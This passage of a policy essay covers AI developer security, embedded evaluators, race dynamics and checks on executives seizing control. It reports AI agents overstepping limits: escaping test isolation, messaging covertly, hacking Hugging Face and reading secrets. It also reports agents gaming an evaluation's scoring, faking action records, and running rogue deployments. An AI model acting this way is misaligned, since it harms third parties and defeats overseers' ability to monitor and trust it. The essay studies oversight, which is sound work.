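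Forethought also points out that several developers could be well protected if the government provided or required strong security. Companies would have a large commercial incentive to meet the standard, and research might make such security cheaper.

### How secure the leading developers are

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed a widely used scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels, defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep away from its weights. In rough terms, the attackers are:

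1. An amateur with a few days and $1,000.
2. A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000.
3. A criminal gang or an insider, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million.
4. A capable intelligence service on a routine operation, with 100 people, a year and $10 million.
5. One of the world's best intelligence services on a top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

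In 2024, the RAND researchers thought developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Those agencies have few experts to lend, which is the strongest argument for having few developers.

Most public evidence on how secure developers are in 2026 comes from security failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

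The incident doesn't show where OpenAI falls on RAND's scale. The agents started inside its network, as an insider would, but there were far more of them than the ten professionals at the third level. OpenAI also reported no theft of weights. Still, the July incident makes it hard to argue that its research systems were safe from a determined insider. OpenAI has since begun isolating its tests more strictly and tightening access to model weights.

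The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal gangs and most insiders. It explicitly did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Those insiders include some of the people best placed to carry out a capture from inside.

### How far inspectors can spread

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two full-time resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, normally for no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The country's more than 50 plants therefore need over 100 resident inspectors, plus specialists who visit from regional offices. The same rule would require only six inspectors for three AI developers and 20 for ten, so finding people who understand frontier models is a bigger constraint than the number needed.

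A country with 30 such evaluators could assign three to each of ten developers, or ten to each of three. The difference matters most if someone has to be on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so allowing for holidays and training, it takes about five people to staff one post around the clock. Three evaluators can't do that, while ten can staff two posts. Constant monitoring may matter more for AI than for nuclear facilities, where inspectors don't keep a constant watch, because AI agents can do a great deal over a weekend.

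The shortage of evaluators may not last. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Their combined $400 million a year would pay for 400 evaluators, even if each cost $1 million a year, including computing. A country that trained that many could cover ten developers as thoroughly as three, which would make the case for a small field much weaker.

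A single group can already compare several developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make those deployments hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

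Being on site doesn't guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors were stationed there. The science of AI evaluation is also less mature than that of nuclear inspection. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested.

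### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the staff who build it.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

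Accenture's independence is open to question. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. American nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget, but they don't choose the inspectors.

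OpenAI began a narrower pilot on November 16 with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo's task is the closest to a search for secret loyalties, but if a developer's chief executive planted the loyalty, it might not count as working against the developer's intentions.

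NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of partners, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

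Control over publication has also caused conflict. As late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, it said, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

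One proposal in those talks would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets, but it would also keep companies from sharing scarce experts, so the number of developers would matter more.

Outsiders with good access can still learn a lot. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). That work predates the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drove the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is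 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

### Racing with fewer rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of how competition affects precautions. Several teams, n in total, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

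A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks losing to a rival would be as bad as a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium level of precaution is

$$s = \frac{c}{1+e(n-1)}$$

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity both lead to fewer precautions. With e at 1, a team whose capability is 2 chooses a precaution level of about 0.67 against two rivals but only 0.2 against nine.

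The table shows the chance of disaster that the model gives when e is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 3.

| What each team knows | Three teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 25% | 73% |
| Every team's capability | 40% | 73% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they give the reply some support. Having three teams instead of ten cuts the risk substantially, however much the teams know about capabilities. The figures also illustrate the paper's more surprising finding, that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead will cut precautions to stay there. An inspector who published how capable each developer's unreleased models were could therefore make the race more dangerous. He could avoid this by reporting capabilities confidentially and publishing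 only his findings about safeguards, but the public would then know less about who was pulling ahead.

Reducing enmity can lower the risk even more than reducing the number of teams. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.2, the risk with ten teams that know only their own capability drops from 73 percent to about 5 percent. With three teams and enmity still at 1, the risk is 25 percent. Developers might care less about losing if they shared the profits, but that would also weaken their incentive to expose one another.

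A regulator could also limit the risk by holding every team to the same minimum level of precaution. If that minimum were 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 percent, however many teams there were. The regulator would have to verify compliance at every site, which is easier with three developers than with ten.

The model makes the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, that the race happens only once, and that precautions always slow developers down. Real developers sell to customers who may prefer a safer product, and Forethought notes that competition can also lead companies to publish safety research and scrutinize each other's systems. Licensing in one country also doesn't remove foreign competitors. If there are three of them, cutting the number of domestic developers from ten to three reduces the total from 13 to six, and the risk in the middle row of the table falls only from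 79 to 57 percent.

The model also covers only accidental disasters, not attempts to seize power. Less racing lowers the risk of capture only if developers use the extra time to guard against it, for example by keeping human reviewers they would otherwise have replaced with AI. A chief executive who wanted to take over the company's systems would have little reason to do this.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

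In July, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability when the models attacked other systems, largely to cheat on the evaluation. No human was trying to seize power, but the incident is a test of how well a large, well-funded developer can monitor what happens on its own computers.

OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and several agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but those leading the response did not know about the message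 board or understand how important the agents' communication was. The evaluations resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face from July 11 to 13.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, partly by using AI to sort its security alerts. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

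OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, and the company connected it to the attack the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility in a post on July 21, more than seven weeks after the first internal observation and nine or ten days after the break-in began.

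Outside investigators, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, started later and learned different things. They agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored answers. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed contained false records of agents' actions, left by small tests of how to fake such records.

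The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and received the most complete set of transcripts only for the last visit. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. They could not query the main model involved in the attack. Because there were so many records to read, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of access to it, which OpenAI provided free, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

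OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So the failure came less from a shortage of staff or tools than from where OpenAI used the tools and who heard about the warnings. Having fewer developers would not have fixed either problem. An embedded evaluator might have taken the observation from May more seriously, but only if someone had told him.

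The attack also shows why outsiders need capable AI of their own. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the malicious code it had to submit. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. A licensing law that ended open release might have left Hugging Face without a suitable model, unless developers had already given defenders special access. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the attack.

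### Whom the monitoring watches

Guards, locked server rooms and background checks protect a company's models from people who are not authorized to have them, but a chief executive is authorized to use the models and can often decide who else is. Even if a developer reached the top of RAND's security scale, where the world's best spies could not steal from it, its chief executive might still control everything in the company.

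Under the terms of their access, Apollo's evaluators must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. This may be a sensible way to keep a careless engineer from revealing trade secrets, but it would also warn an executive plotting a coup that an employee had approached the evaluators.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But even a mistaken belief that talking to evaluators is dangerous would make employees less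 likely to report an executive.

Evaluators also have reason to keep the company's goodwill, because a developer that can end an inspection has power over the inspector even if it never threatens to do so. Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings, but METR and Redwood acknowledged, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

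State inspectors avoid some of these problems, because a licensing agency can enter without an invitation. But they work for the government, which might itself try to take control of the developers. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. That June, he removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A president planning to misuse AI systems could try to replace the head of a licensing agency in the same way.

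The private evaluators would not necessarily notice what soldiers or intelligence officers do with the models on classified networks. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let them examine the companies' models and safeguards, but not this use. The evaluators would need security clearances to see it, and the government decides who gets those.

### Controls that bind the people at the top

A developer could stop its chief executive from deleting the log of his instructions to internal models by immediately sending a copy to an outside organization. If he switched off the log, the gap would alert that organization. The organization would not have to read every entry at first, as long as it could search them later.

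A rule that two people must approve changes to a model would restrain a chief executive only if they were independent of him and of each other. Two vice-presidents who both report to him would not be independent. A safety officer whom only the board could dismiss would come closer, but the board might give in to the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A stronger rule would require one of the approvals to come from someone outside the company.

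In response to the July attack, OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a useful model because doing nothing leads to a pause, which helps against a senior person who wants to delay a decision. To make it work against the chief executive, a licence could forbid him to restart the activity without outside approval.

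Employees also need a private way to reach evaluators. A permit could give all staff the right to speak to evaluators without telling the company, while making it illegal to pass on model weights or publish trade secrets. Developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to hire the evaluators and assign them to companies. Developers then couldn't choose their own evaluators or stop paying one who found something embarrassing.

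None of this would restrain a president who controlled the licensing agency, unless the findings also went elsewhere. Evaluators could send the same urgent report simultaneously to the agency, the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee, and a court. If a president had an independent 40 percent chance of silencing each of the three, his chance of silencing all of them would be 6.4 percent. This calculation fails if the recipients aren't independent. For example, an agency and an inspector general provide little more protection than one of them alone if the president can dismiss both.

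State governments are useful recipients because a president can't dismiss their officials. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Alabama's attorney general, who belongs to the other party, has subpoenaed the company. A federal licence that took away the states' power to investigate would remove this check, even if it put more federal inspectors at each site.

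Each additional recipient could leak information or become a target for spies. But recipients can do most of their work without the model weights, because logs, test results and sworn statements would usually show whether someone had misused a system. The reports should also cover the government's orders. If officials demanded a version of a model without its usual restrictions, the developer could be required to notify Congress and a court before delivering it. Only people with the necessary clearance would receive the classified details.
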